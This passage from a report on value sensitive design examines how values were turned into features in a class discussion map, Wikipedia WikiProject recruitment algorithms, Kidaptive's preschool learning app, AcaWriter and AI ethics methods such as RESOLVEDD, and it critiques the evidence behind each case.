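The instructor-only filters raise a question of fairness and of what Chen and Zhu call epistemic agency, roughly students' ability to direct their own learning. Students also need to find things in the discussion, but more controls might only burden them. The proposed compromise gives students the filters for tags and named entities and leaves search by name to instructors. Of all the redesigns, this is the closest to a requirement that an engineer could build and check, because the filters already exist and only the permissions would have to change.

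Chen and Zhu based all of these proposals on inspecting the tool and on their own knowledge of university classes. They did not interview students or build anything. They call the ideas tentative and say that empirical and technical work would have to follow. Nobody appears to have reported doing that work or changing the Northwestern tool.

Yellowdig now has its own network map. *Network Graph*, the company's help page for instructors, designers and administrators, describes circles with members' profile photographs, joined by arrows for comments and replies. Students cannot open the map and instead get a page about their own participation. This spares quiet students the embarrassment of classmates seeing them at the edge, more completely than any of Chen and Zhu's proposals would. It also shows students less than the Northwestern map did and instructors more, including a table that sorts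 the class by number of connections. The company says the map helps staff find isolated members, who may have fallen behind because of social anxiety, family circumstances or trouble with the course. There is no sign that Chen and Zhu's analysis influenced the design.

Prock, Bertini and Correll (2026) argue in *Charting the Moral Universe* that tacit values shape choices such as a map's layout whether or not anyone states them, even when a programmer sees the choice as technical or accepts the default. They interviewed 20 experienced designers, researchers, journalists and artists who work with data visualisation, and drew up a list of 68 values from the interviews. They warn that designers may consider their ethical duties done once they have presented the data clearly. The Northwestern map shows why that is not enough, since its edge is a problem precisely because everyone can read it.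 The researchers picked many of their interviewees for prominent work on data ethics, so the list is a better guide to what a designer could consider than to what an ordinary dashboard team does consider.

### Recruiting editors for WikiProjects

The Wikipedia team went much further, building the system and measuring what it did. WikiProjects are groups of volunteers who improve Wikipedia's coverage of a topic, such as medicine or military history. They can give newcomers advice, tasks and some protection from editors who undo their work. There were once about 2,157 WikiProjects, but only 506 were active by July 2017. Organisers wanted new members, but an average of 38,628 new editors registered every month, too many for them to watch.

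The researchers planned software that would go through editing records and recommend people to invite. They had reasons to tread carefully. Automated tools that undo bad edits had already driven away many well-meaning beginners, and Wikipedia's policies threaten disruptive researchers with the loss of their editing privileges. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, set out the five stages they followed:

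1. Identify the stakeholders and find out what they value.
2. Choose algorithms that reflect those values, and build prototypes.
3. Work out with the community how to run a trial.
4. Put the algorithms to use, gather feedback and revise them.
5. Evaluate whether people accept the system, whether it is accurate, and how it affects the community.

In the first stage, the team posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 active projects, and 59 members of 17 projects answered. Organisers tended to prefer recruits with some experience. They wanted to see the reasons for each recommendation and to send the invitations themselves. One objected to any plan to "coldly spam invites by algorithm".

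The team took the interests of newcomers, and of Wikipedia as a whole, from earlier research and did not survey newcomers. That research had found that Wikipedia was losing editors because so few beginners stayed, and that newcomers did well in a project if they shared its interests or already had personal ties to its members. Chen and Zhu later listed as a survey finding that both newcomers and organisers valued shared interests and personal ties. The fuller paper does not support this, because some organisers doubted that personal ties mattered much and the account of newcomers came from the literature.

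### Value dams and flows

The team turned these conflicting wishes into a design by adapting a technique called value dams and flows. A value dam is a design option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose, and the team removes it. A value flow is an option that a good share of them find appealing, and the team gives it priority among those that remain. Researchers used the technique to choose features and management policies for the shared store of code and answers described earlier. Another group, working on a phone application for parents and teenagers, used it to decide which data about the teenagers not to collect at all.

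Strong objections thus count for more than mild approval. A feature that 60 people in 100 like is removed if 12 strongly object, while one that 40 like can stay if only 3 strongly object. Nobody has established the right threshold for strong objections, but projects have used roughly 7 to 10 per cent.

The result depends heavily on whom the team asks. Suppose a company surveys 90 managers and 10 programmers about a screen that shows each programmer's commits. Six programmers strongly object and no manager does. They are 6 per cent of respondents, so a 7 per cent threshold would not stop the screen, even though 60 per cent of the programmers strongly object to it. Applying the threshold to each group separately would stop the screen, but would not help a group that the team left out of the survey.

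Zhu and colleagues removed options that some stakeholders strongly objected to, which ruled out automatic invitations. They favoured options that appealed to some stakeholders and met no strong objection from others. They set no percentage threshold for these decisions. Where preferences differed, they built several versions and tried them side by side.

### Four ways to find a recruit

That is why the system had four algorithms. Two of them looked for shared interests and two for relationships:

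- **Rule-based:** count the candidate's recent edits to articles that belong to the project.
- **Category-based:** describe the candidate's editing history and the project's topic by their weight in each of Wikipedia's 12 top-level categories, then measure how similar the two profiles are.
- **Bonds-based:** count the messages that the candidate has left on the personal discussion pages of current members.
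- **Co-edit-based:** compare the articles that the candidate has edited with those that current members have edited.

The last of these divides the number of shared articles by the square roots of both people's totals. If the candidate has edited the set of articles *A* and the member the set *B*, then

similarity = |*A* ∩ *B*| / (√|*A*| × √|*B*|).

If a member has edited 100 articles, a beginner who has edited only 4, all of them among those 100, scores 4 / (2 × 10) = 0.2. Someone who has edited 16 articles and shares 8 with the member also scores 8 / (4 × 10) = 0.2. A simple count of shared articles would have scored the second person twice as high, so this formula gives beginners a better chance. The rule-based algorithm does not adjust for how many articles each person has edited.

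The team also protected beginners by ranking inexperienced newcomers, with 5 to 99 edits, separately from experienced newcomers, with 100 to 999. In a single ranking, the experienced newcomers would have crowded out the inexperienced ones. The team excluded editors with more than a thousand edits because they probably already knew about WikiProjects.

Organisers received a table of about 12 names at a time, with each person's total edits, a reason for the recommendation and a button for sending an invitation.

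### Six months of recommendations

The researchers published their plan on a public Wikimedia forum, and interested organisers signed up. *A novel approach to recruit members for your project!* (2017), an announcement by the tool's developer in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, quoted some early users. Most of the comments were warm, as expected in an announcement, but an organiser of Women in Red, which works on Wikipedia's coverage of women, said that the first lists were hard to interpret. They included many people who had written about women for years and plainly did not want to join.

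The team sent out four batches of recommendations in six months and made its changes after the first two. Organisers had found the explanations unhelpful because they summarised the research behind each algorithm, so the team instead explained why a candidate might be useful to the project. It also filtered out candidates whom Wikipedia had blocked, banned or warned, and raised the matching thresholds to improve the lists. It withdrew the bonds-based and category-based algorithms, whose logic had confused some organisers. It later brought back the category-based one with a new explanation, but there is no mention of the bonds-based one returning.

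| What people wanted | How the team knew | Feature | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final say on invitations | Survey of organisers | Organisers choose from a list and send invitations themselves | They invited 100 of 385 recommended editors |
| Experienced recruits | Survey of organisers | A ranking for people with 100 to 999 edits | Their activity fell much less if an organiser invited them |
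| Support for beginners | Earlier research | A separate ranking for people with 5 to 99 edits | Organisers invited them about as often, with no detectable effect |
| Personal ties | Earlier research | Bonds-based and co-edit-based algorithms | The team withdrew the bonds-based one after the first batch |
| Reasons for each name | Survey of organisers | An explanation beside each recommendation | The team rewrote the explanations after the first batch |
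| Reliable recruits | Survey, then complaints about the first batch | A filter for blocks, bans and warnings | In use from the second batch |

Organisers' control over invitations is the clearest example so far in this report of a value successfully turned into a feature. People asked for it, the team made it a specific requirement, and the software met that requirement. It helped that the organisers were the users, and that the feature meant leaving out a piece of automation.

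The table has no row for the privacy of the people on the lists. In the trade-offs it recorded, the team treated newcomers as people looking for mentors, collaborators and interesting topics. Organisers opted in to the trial, but the newcomers did not choose to have an algorithm compare them or an organiser rate them from 1 to 5. All Wikipedia edits are public and a friendly invitation is a mild consequence, so the harm was probably small. Still, the lists combined public records into a judgement about a person, which Solove calls aggregation. The team used invented names in the published screenshot, which shows that it knew the lists were sensitive.

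### What the evaluation found

Twenty-six organisers signed up, and 16 of them, representing 18 projects, actively used the tool. They gave 229 ratings of how well a recommended editor fitted their project. The rule-based algorithm did best, averaging 3.24 out of 5, and organisers invited 47 per cent of its candidates. The co-edit-based algorithm averaged 2.76 (28 per cent invited), the category-based one 2.36 (16 per cent) and the bonds-based one 2.33 (22 per cent). Zhu and colleagues conclude that the community received the tool well, and the organisers they quote liked it. But the average rating for both kinds of newcomer was just under 2.9, below the midpoint of the scale.

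The organisers invited 34 per cent of the experienced newcomers and 32 per cent of the inexperienced ones. These rates were almost equal, so the separate rankings worked on this measure.

The team then compared how much people edited the project's articles in the week before and the week after. Most newcomers to Wikipedia soon stop editing, and activity dropped in every group. Among experienced newcomers whom the algorithms had picked, it fell by 62 per cent if nobody contacted them and by only 19 per cent if an organiser invited them. That difference of 43 percentage points is a good result, but the invited newcomers still edited less than before. Zhu and colleagues call it a 43 per cent increase over the baseline, and *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), a study of software that assigns pupils to schools, repeats the error by saying that experienced newcomers "increased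 their contributions".

For inexperienced newcomers, an invitation made no detectable difference. Those who received one kept 19 per cent of their activity, and those who did not kept 18 per cent. The researchers analysed inexperienced and experienced editors separately and did not test whether the effect of an invitation differed between them. A rough check is possible using the published standard errors. The difference between the two effects is 0.43 − 0.01 = 0.42, with a standard error of about √(0.16² + 0.09²) = 0.18. The difference is a little over twice its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

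It is harder to say whether the invitations caused the benefit, because organisers decided whom to invite and could look through a candidate's history first. The researchers also sent a standard invitation to a random selection of suitable editors, and this had no detectable effect. The organisers' invitations may have helped because of the personal welcome or the help that followed it, or the organisers may have picked people who were going to stay anyway. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and propose an experiment to separate them. Organisers would name everyone they would invite, and a random subset would then receive invitations.

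They also report that the extra work on projects did not reduce invited editors' work elsewhere on Wikipedia, but the evidence for this is thin. The margin of error is wide enough to include both a complete collapse in their other editing and a tripling of it.

### Where five edits matter

Chen and Zhu write that the wider Wikipedia community cared most about bringing in "brand-new" editors. Two of the system's rules, both of which used the number five, could work against these editors.

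Candidates needed at least five edits in the previous month, so the system excluded someone who had registered that week and corrected two spelling mistakes. The rule has a practical justification, since it is hard to infer a person's interests from two edits, and the researchers followed existing Wikimedia definitions. But many people who try Wikipedia and give up must do so before their fifth edit, and the system could not invite them.

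The team added the other rule after the second batch. The rule-based algorithm then recommended people only if they had made at least five edits to the project's own articles in the previous month, up from one. The threshold was the same for both groups of newcomers, but beginners had to make a larger share of their edits there to meet it. A person with 5 edits that month needed all of them to be on those articles, a person with 20 needed a quarter, and a person with 200 needed one in forty.

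How much the threshold mattered depends on the project. A popular project may have had dozens of beginners with five relevant edits, and since the system showed only the top few, the threshold would have changed nothing. In a small project, it could have emptied the beginners' list. The threshold also applied to the algorithm whose candidates were most likely to be invited. The almost equal invitation rates cover only people who made it onto a list, so they don't show how much the threshold mattered. Finding out would require a count of how many beginners each rule removed, which Zhu and colleagues do not give.

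The thresholds therefore disadvantage the newest editors, to an unknown extent. Lowering them might not have helped much, because inexperienced newcomers who did receive invitations showed no measurable benefit, and one replied that he or she could not find the project page. Zhu and colleagues suggest sending such newcomers first to the Teahouse, a forum where beginners can ask questions.

The filter for warnings may have done more harm than either threshold. Organisers had good reason to ask for it, because they had found vandals on their lists. But beginners also get warnings while they learn the rules. One argument for WikiProjects was that they protect new editors from unfair treatment, and the filter excludes some of the people who most need that protection. Filtering out only blocked and banned editors, and showing organisers any warnings, would have left the final judgement to organisers,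 as they said they wanted.

### Whose values, and in what order

When the team added the filter, it put organisers' wish for reliable recruits ahead of beginners' need for protection. Value sensitive design has no rule for deciding whether that was right, and this is the most persistent criticism of it.

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that asking stakeholders what they value, as the method does, shows what they want but not what anyone ought to want. So the method cannot distinguish "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims", as *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) quotes her. Kegalle, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services*, add that she found its ways of identifying stakeholders unclear and thought it lacked a structured ethical framework for resolving conflicts. She wanted designers to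 adopt an explicit ethical theory, and the researchers Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren have also called for one.

The Wikipedia project largely supports her view. Zhu and colleagues write that they use "value" interchangeably with motivations, perspectives, needs and interests. They therefore recorded an organiser's preference for productive recruits and a beginner's need for help in the same table, as pluses and minuses. Ranking beginners separately was a defensible moral decision, but it came from the researchers' judgement and was not required by any of the five stages.

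Zhu and colleagues take their reply from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who argues that people can recognise that one arrangement is more just than another without knowing what a perfectly just one would look like. The team aimed for progress and did not claim to remove every bias. Sen's argument answers the demand for a complete theory but not the demand for a standard, since somebody still has to decide which of two filters is the improvement, and organisers and beginners might disagree.

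Other critics think the method already gives researchers too much authority. Alan Borning, one of its founders, and Michael Muller argued that its lists of supposedly universal values let researchers define what matters. They wanted designers to disclose their own judgements and give participants more influence. Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues proposed starting with fieldwork to learn what people value in their own lives before defining any values. *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020) moved in this direction by studying what various groups around Wikipedia wanted from its machine-learning systems. These criticisms conflict with that of Manders-Huits, because an ethical theory gives the team grounds for overruling a stakeholder, a power that Borning and Muller wanted to restrain.

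Both sides have a point, but they are concerned with different risks. Fieldwork helps prevent researchers from misunderstanding the people they are designing for. It helps little when researchers understand every group but the groups want incompatible things, as organisers and beginners did.

Some recent proposals try to supply the missing theory. Jacobs used the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that every person needs for a dignified life. Maocheia-Ricci and Law generalise this idea by having a team pick a political philosophy suited to the community it is working with and take its values from there. Their example draws on Eva Kittay, who criticised John Rawls's list of five basic goods that a just society distributes and added a sixth, care for people who depend on others and support for those who look after them. A team designing for older people or people with disabilities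 would then consider care from the start, even if nobody mentioned it in an interview. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* bases its approach on virtue ethics and lets a team use virtues from any tradition.

Rawls's list of goods includes the social bases of self-respect, so a team that accepted it would have a reason to stop the Northwestern map from displaying quiet students to their classmates, even if most of the class enjoyed it. But a team could pick whichever philosophy suits its product. Maocheia-Ricci and Law's example is also hypothetical, so there is no evidence yet of what their approach would change in a finished system.

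Ranking values is a separate problem, because a theory can supply ten values that conflict with one another. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) reports growing support for the best-worst method. In this method, an expert names the most and least important values and compares all the others with those two, and a calculation turns the comparisons into weights. Explicit weights are easier to challenge, but they reflect the expert's judgment, and some researchers worry that they misrepresent what users care about.

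According to Kegalle and colleagues, Kozlovski argues that some values cannot be measured on a single scale. The proposed alternative is parity, which means that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. A team facing such a choice cannot calculate the answer, so it has to decide and give its reasons.

Other work from 2026 concentrates on who gets considered. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) points out that almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder, so researchers end up choosing by intuition, and it uses imagined cases to make those intuitions explicit. Kegalle and colleagues advise designers of location-based services to work through scenes in which people share a space. In their study of rented e-scooters in Melbourne, this brings in pedestrians, who never open the app. The same exercise would have helped with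 the class map, since anyone who imagined a quiet student watching classmates look at the screen would have found the problem with the edge before a programmer chose the layout.

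## Three education projects: what developers said and wrote down

Teams that build learning analytics have plenty of ethical guidance to consult. Sharon Slade and Paul Prinsloo published a framework in 2013 that starts from the unequal power between universities and their students. In 2016, Hendrik Drachsler and Wolfgang Greller produced a checklist called DELICATE, and Niall Sclater described a code of practice for Jisc, a British body that supports technology in universities. Sclater's code alone has eight areas and 86 sub-categories, according to *Mapping the Ethics of Learning Analytics in Higher Education* (Cerratto Pargman and McGrath, 2021). The code was meant mainly to remove barriers to adoption, so it presents ethical problems largely as hurdles, whereas Slade and Prinsloo also question whether surveillance of students is acceptable. The *Guest Editorial* of a special issue on ethics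 and privacy in learning analytics lists 22 challenges.

This may have little effect on the software. In *New Vistas on Responsible Learning Analytics*, Cerratto Pargman, McGrath and colleagues (2023) cite earlier papers to report that practitioners often do not follow the checklists and that very few education providers have put a framework into practice. Simon Knight, who co-wrote *New Vistas*, also co-wrote one of those earlier papers and has proposed an alternative to checklists, so he is not a neutral source.

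Direct evidence is scarce. Cerratto Pargman and McGrath looked for studies of ethics in learning analytics published up to 2019, and only 21 of the 73 articles that passed their first screening had collected any data. Most of the 21 surveyed opinion, and the respondents more often represented institutions than students. Even small studies of the people who build these systems are therefore useful.

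### Twelve interviews about student agency

In *Supporting Student Agency with a Student-Facing Learning Analytics Dashboard*, Kaveri, Silvola and Muukkonen (2023) analysed twelve interviews with members of an interdisciplinary team developing a dashboard for students. They asked about one value, student agency, which is roughly a student's ability to take an active part in directing their own studies.

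The team members had different ideas of what agency meant, but they agreed that students show it when they plan their studies strategically and when they interpret and use feedback from a dashboard. The researchers analysed the interviews using psychologist Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory, which emphasises planning and reflection. This may have made it easier for them to find agreement about planning.

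Students can mean something else by agency. Silvola had also studied what trainee teachers expected of learning analytics. *Four roles for learning analytics* (2021), an article from SoLAR, the field's research society, describes the results. The trainees, too, wanted help with planning, such as information about which courses would suit different careers. But they also wanted to decide when and how to use the tools, and to take part in discussions of how the university manages their data.

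These two meanings lead to different software, just as the different meanings of privacy did in Van de Poel's health app. If agency means planning, the team might build a timeline of a student's remaining courses. If it means a say over data, the team might need a setting that turns the analysis off, and the university might need students on the committee that decides who sees the results. A team could build the timeline, find that students like it, and truthfully report that its dashboard supports agency, even though students still have no say over their data.

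Asking students would reveal the difference, but Kaveri and colleagues found that team members disagreed about involving them. Involving students need not take a large project. In *A Participatory Approach to Designing a Student-Facing Dashboard*, Herodotou, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) used a questionnaire and focus groups with 20 students in online and distance education to help choose which data points a dashboard should show. Choosing what to show is still a narrower decision than choosing which data the university should keep.

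The developers also said that poor communication within the team and limited resources held up the work. Kaveri's later dissertation, summarised in the University of Oulu's *How to implement learning analytics with agency in mind*, covers 127 participants at a Finnish institution, including students, developers, teachers and advisers. Developers there described design choices based on their interpretations of students' needs and on technical constraints. The dissertation also found that accountability at the institution was unclear, which is a problem for any checklist because somebody has to be responsible for completing it and acting on the answers.

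Interviews like these are good evidence of what developers believe and intend. To find out which idea of agency reached the students, a researcher would have to compare the answers with the dashboard itself.

### Privacy in a game for preschoolers

In *Designing values in an adaptive learning platform*, Verhagen, Dalibert and colleagues (2016) make that kind of comparison for Kidaptive, a Californian startup. Its main product, Leo's Pad, was a series of animated episodes and mini-games covering 25 early learning skills. The company's software used each child's results to adjust the games and build a profile, and a separate app showed parents how the child was doing.

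Two of the five authors worked for Kidaptive, and the other three were at universities in Maastricht, London and Tilburg. After the product was finished, they compared it with privacy by design, Ann Cavoukian's set of seven principles for building privacy into a system from the start. One principle is to make privacy the default setting, and another is to avoid trade-offs and find solutions that serve both privacy and the designers' other aims.

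In the simplest decision, Kidaptive asked parents for the month and year of a child's birth but not the day, because it needed the child's age only to the month to judge the child's level. In a city with 3,650 births a year, about ten children share an exact birth date and about 300 share a birth month. The practical gain is smaller than that thirtyfold difference, because the company also asked for the child's name. But if the records leaked, they would not contain a full date of birth, which many organisations use to check identity. The team succeeded by leaving something out, as with the organisers' control over Wikipedia invitations.

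Gender was harder. The software needed it only to choose pronouns in messages such as "She reached the next level today!", and some parents did not want to state it. The designers discussed asking how the app should refer to the child instead, which was still only a concept when Verhagen and colleagues wrote about it. This would have been kinder to families who find the question awkward but done little for privacy, since a stored preference for "she" reveals almost as much as a stored gender.

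Kidaptive also explained, next to its questions, why it wanted each piece of information. Verhagen and colleagues rightly count this as transparency, but they also hope that parents who understand how the data is used will become willing to share more. So the feature supports informed choice but may also work against collecting as little data as possible.

Elsewhere privacy clashed openly with convenience or with the business:

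- Kidaptive stored children's photographs only on the device. A parent who added a picture on the tablet would not find it in the app on their phone, where many would expect it.
- Leo's Pad originally asked for no information about players, so that children could start at once. The company then had trouble contacting parents, and later had trouble making sure that these early users did not have to pay when it began to charge.
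- In another game, Hodoo English, the company emailed parents a link that opened their child's report without a password. Anyone with access to the email could presumably read the report.

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that trade-offs are unavoidable, and that privacy by design is little help because its aim is to avoid them. They are right that it offers no way to choose between conflicting values. But their examples don't show that these conflicts were unavoidable. A link that expired after a day, or that opened the report inside the parent's own app, would have kept most of the convenience with much less risk. Kidaptive could have encrypted the photographs so that only the parent's phone could open them, although this would have taken more engineering. Cavoukian's principle of avoiding trade-offs is too optimistic as a description of design, but it is a good reason to look for such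 options first. Verhagen and colleagues prefer value sensitive design because it covers more values and more stakeholders, though it has no rule for ranking them either.

They claim only that ethicists who work with designers from an early stage may encourage reflection, and that philosophers, lawyers and social scientists might help to map the issues. The case cannot test this, because it reconstructs decisions that had already shaped the product. If anything, the birth-month decision suggests that developers can protect privacy without an ethicist. The better argument for involving outsiders is that a company that sells its product to parents has little reason to ask some of the questions the paper leaves open, such as whether a child should be able to keep something out of the report that parents read.

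### Micro-ethics and the reflective design case

*A reflective design case of practical micro-ethics in learning analytics* (Knight, Shibani and Buckingham Shum, 2023) is about decisions as small as those concerning the day of a child's birth or the choice of a pronoun, which no checklist is likely to cover. Micro-ethics is the study of the small, everyday choices through which people act on their values, often without seeing them as ethical choices. The idea draws on Marilys Guillemin and Lynn Gillam, who in 2004 contrasted the formal approval of research with the "ethically important moments" that arise once it is under way. For example, an interviewee may unexpectedly reveal something painful, and the researcher has to decide on the spot whether to ask more.

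Knight and colleagues argue that most published cases in educational technology are too clear-cut to help with such moments. In one, a university president wanted to use predictive analytics to remove students who were unlikely to finish, and compared this to drowning bunnies. The problem there is obvious, so the case doesn't help a developer decide whether to add a spelling checker.

They propose the reflective design case, in which a team writes up its own project. The team first describes the system and its setting, then lists the rules and conventions that applied, from national research policy down to the university's privacy statement. Finally, it goes through the phases of the work, stating each ethical tension as a question and giving the decision and the reasons for it. A table at the end pairs tensions with decisions. The case therefore records deliberation more fully than the CENS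 worksheet, which developers completed before they had built anything.

The method is partly a response to value sensitive design, which Knight and colleagues find inadequate for their purpose. They say that value sensitive design pays too little attention to how teachers use a technology in a particular task, separates benefits from harms when the two occur together, and does not help with decisions made during the work. The complaint about benefits and harms seems overstated, since value tensions are central to value sensitive design. The complaint about timing is stronger. For instance, Chen and Zhu's desk review of the class discussion map began after the map was built.

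### Three decisions about AcaWriter

Knight and colleagues describe AcaWriter, a tool at the University of Technology Sydney that gives students automatic feedback on academic writing. Work began in 2014, and the case covers about six years. AcaWriter searches for rhetorical moves, which are passages that serve a recognisable purpose in an argument, such as contrasting two views.

Some instructors asked for a spelling and grammar checker. The team refused because building one would take resources from other features, and because feedback on writing already tends to focus on surface errors. This decision left AcaWriter less fair to students who make such errors, because its rules rely on the grammatical relations between words and it is less likely to recognise a rhetorical move in a sentence with mistakes. If a student writes "in contarst to erlier studies" and the software misses the contrast,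 she gets less feedback than a classmate who spelled the same words correctly, and she may conclude that her argument was at fault.

The team decided to warn users about the tool's limits and to use it in classes where students also had access to a checker such as Grammarly. Whether that was enough depends on how many students ran the checker first and how many moves AcaWriter still missed, but Knight and colleagues give no figures for either. They also do not consider correcting the spelling silently before the analysis, which might have removed most of the disadvantage without drawing attention to surface errors, though it could also have introduced mistakes. An outsider can suggest this alternative only because the team wrote down both the problem and its reasons for refusing.

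The team also decided to use past student assignments and their grades to test AcaWriter, because no open collection of student writing existed. The students had not specifically agreed to this, but when they first logged in to the university's systems, they had accepted a privacy statement that allowed the university to analyse de-identified information for "quality improvement initiatives". The team argued for a waiver of consent on the grounds that the risk was negligible, that asking the students would be difficult because the data were historic, and that they would probably have said yes. The university's research ethics committee granted the waiver.

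In making that case, Knight and colleagues write that nobody could have reconnected the essays to the students. Elsewhere in the article, they say that names and student numbers appeared in headers, footers, cover sheets and the essays themselves. Mistyped numbers were especially hard to remove, presumably because a search for the correct number would miss them. The team removed what it could but acknowledges that the data may still contain identifiers, which contradicts the first statement. The danger was probably small, since only the research team had access to the data and it published only aggregate results and composite examples. But anyone who relied on the first statement would have thought the students were better protected than they were.

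Later, when classes used AcaWriter as part of their coursework, the team told students about the research after the task and let them opt out. It argued that low participation would have undermined the analysis. Cerratto Pargman and colleagues describe the same general conflict between the benefits of complete data and respect for people's right to decide. The AcaWriter team largely chose complete data, but acknowledges that waiving consent can damage trust in research.

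The team also limited how much depended on the software. It chose to give feedback for practice rather than marks, because AcaWriter had no information about the content of a course and because machine marking could have replaced human markers. The feedback therefore goes to students and gives instructors little direct insight into individuals, whereas the Yellowdig map gave instructors extra ways to search a class. The team added a notice that "the machine does not understand your writing" and released the tool to students only with an instructor's involvement. In the first trial, students used it only after handing in their assignments, so that it could not distract them from the work.

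Funders tend to ask how many people use a tool. Knight and colleagues point out that a team can raise that number by choosing large classes, even if other students would learn more from the tool. They judged AcaWriter by its effect on learning instead.

### What the accounts leave out

A feature that a team rejects leaves no trace in the software, so someone who examines only the finished product would not know to ask about it. Of these three studies, the AcaWriter case gives the best account of a rejected feature, because the people who refused the spelling checker wrote the account themselves. Interviewers can hear about a rejected feature only if a developer remembers it and chooses to mention it.

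The weakness of self-reporting is that the team chooses what to include. Knight and colleagues admit to several tensions, but they defend nearly every decision they describe, and no student or instructor gives a separate account. The Kidaptive paper has some of the same weakness, despite its three academic authors. The employees could explain why early versions asked for no data, which an outsider might never have learned, but they also had an interest in how the company looked. The paper says that questions of children's privacy "seem to have found a straightforward resolution" and soon afterwards describes the report links without passwords. It reports no attempt to test the protections.

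The twelve interviews avoid part of this problem because they record disagreement. Kaveri and colleagues found that some team members disagreed about what agency meant and whether to involve students, which a jointly written article might have left out. Such articles tend to present a single team view, so readers of the AcaWriter case cannot tell whether anyone argued for the spelling checker to the end.

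Because the AcaWriter case was written afterwards, readers can learn which reasons the team now accepts and check whether the software fits them, but they cannot tell which reason settled the matter at the time. The team may have refused the spelling checker because it had no programmer to spare and worked out the educational argument later, or the other way round. The difference matters to another team learning from the case, because a shortage of programmers, unlike an educational objection, is a reason to reconsider next year. Readers also cannot tell whether anyone had noticed the disadvantage to poor spellers before the decision.

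Documents written during a project can help check the reasons published later. Knight and colleagues list seven ethics applications, with reference numbers from 2015 to 2019, that somebody with access could use for this. But teams write these applications to obtain approval, so they need not mention decisions that don't require it, such as leaving out a spelling checker. Reports kept during development can record such decisions before anyone knows how they will turn out.

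Recent work still relies on builders' own accounts. Egea, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Practice Change*, describe a dashboard for teachers they helped design at the same Sydney university. They present the paper as a good practice report, a format that gives a team little reason to discuss what it dropped or got wrong.

Even a complete account of development can miss decisions made after people start using the system. *Designing a Human-centred Learning Analytics Dashboard In-use* reports interviews with five nursing teachers who had used a dashboard to lead discussions with 224 students in 56 teams. The dashboard's features and the teaching both changed during that use. If a teacher started showing one team's results to another, that would be a decision about privacy, and the developers might never hear of it.

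## Ethically aligned design in software projects: RESOLVEDD and ECCOLA

A team is more likely to record its deliberations as it works if someone tells it what to write down and when. Researchers at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland have been working on this since 2018. They started from the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* and tried RESOLVEDD, a method borrowed from business ethics. Then they made a deck of cards, ECCOLA, and later turned the cards' questions into backlog items. Only one of the real projects they describe was clearly an analytics system, one for estimating how passengers move through a harbour. The others are relevant because their developers also had to turn principles into features.

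### What the IEEE document asks for

The first full edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* has eight general principles: human rights, well-being, data agency, effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse and competence. Fairness is not among them. Data agency means people can access their own data and control who receives them, which is close to the idea of privacy as control.

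The document presents issues in AI ethics and draws on the research literature to suggest ways to deal with each one. Its recommendations to developers include documenting how they built a system and giving users technical information about it. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, complain that it contains very little a team could act on. For example, a developer who accepts the principle of data agency still has to work out whether programmers should see their own commit counts and what happens if they dispute them. The IEEE document acknowledges the gap between research and practice, and the same programme later produced IEEE 7000, a standard that sets out a process.

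According to Tan and Hoffmann (2026), industrial companies mostly set down their approach to AI ethics in internal guidelines, and AlgorithmWatch has collected more than 165 sets of AI ethics guidelines.

### Six people, one answer

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI systems. Two were data scientists at a software company with more than 400 employees. The others worked for a small healthcare software firm, a small firm serving the process industry, a multinational consultancy and a multinational in the vehicle business. All six said that taking ethics into account was useful for their organisation, but that their AI development practices did not do so.

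The word "ethics" was part of the trouble. The chief technology officer of the process-industry firm said, "I actually try to use the word 'ethics' as little as possible", because everyone understands it differently and may decide it has nothing to do with their work. The interviewers had expected this and mostly asked practical questions, such as whether anyone could trace a decision back to the person who made it.

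The companies did better on these. Four of the five had taken steps to keep track of who decided what, mainly through documentation. The healthcare firm had removed functions from its system to make the results more predictable. The companies had no method for ethics, but some of what they did for customers or regulators also protected people. The interviews contain little about fairness because the researchers left it out, noting that the IEEE document also omitted it.

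They do show how a team building an analytics system might overlook harm. Some respondents, thinking mainly of physical injury, felt that their systems could not directly hurt anyone, for instance because the product was business intelligence, software that summarises a company's data for its managers. In the invented dashboard, the manager who works out one programmer's 17 commits causes no physical injury either, so a team that thinks of harm this way could miss the loss of privacy.

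Respondents also left the final responsibility with users, but believed that users would gain little from seeing how the system worked. Vakkuri and colleagues point out that these views conflict, since someone who does not understand how software reached a suggestion cannot judge it well.

Six interviewees are too few to represent an industry. The researchers attribute the gap largely to a lack of tools, but their interviews only partly support this. Neither the chief technology officer nor the healthcare developer was asking for a tool. The officer avoided the subject because people might think it irrelevant, and the developer said that strict regulation left the team thinking about ethics even less.

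### RESOLVEDD: nine steps and five prototypes

The Jyväskylä researchers looked for an existing method for AI ethics in early 2018 and found none, so they borrowed RESOLVEDD. Pfeiffer and Forsberg had introduced it in a 1993 textbook to teach practical ethics to undergraduates with no background in philosophy. Its name comes from its nine steps:

1. Review the background and details of the case.
2. Estimate the ethical conflict in it.
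3. List the main possible solutions.
4. State the important outcomes of each solution.
5. Describe the likely impact of each on people's lives.
6. Explain which values each solution upholds or violates.
7. Evaluate the solutions.
8. Decide on one and justify it.
9. Defend the decision against objections.

The developers of the invented dashboard could use these steps to decide what to do about the office filter. They would compare removing it with fixing the groups in advance, and work out what managers would lose and what the sixth programmer would gain. They would then have to defend their choice to a manager who wanted the filter. But the method starts from a conflict that somebody has already noticed, so it would not have helped them discover that a manager could do the subtraction.

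RESOLVEDD does not favour any ethical theory and leaves users to apply their own values. It can therefore be criticised, as Manders-Huits criticised value sensitive design, for offering no standard for judging those values. A biology teacher who had used it earlier found it time-consuming and complained that it gave users no indication of whether they had succeeded.

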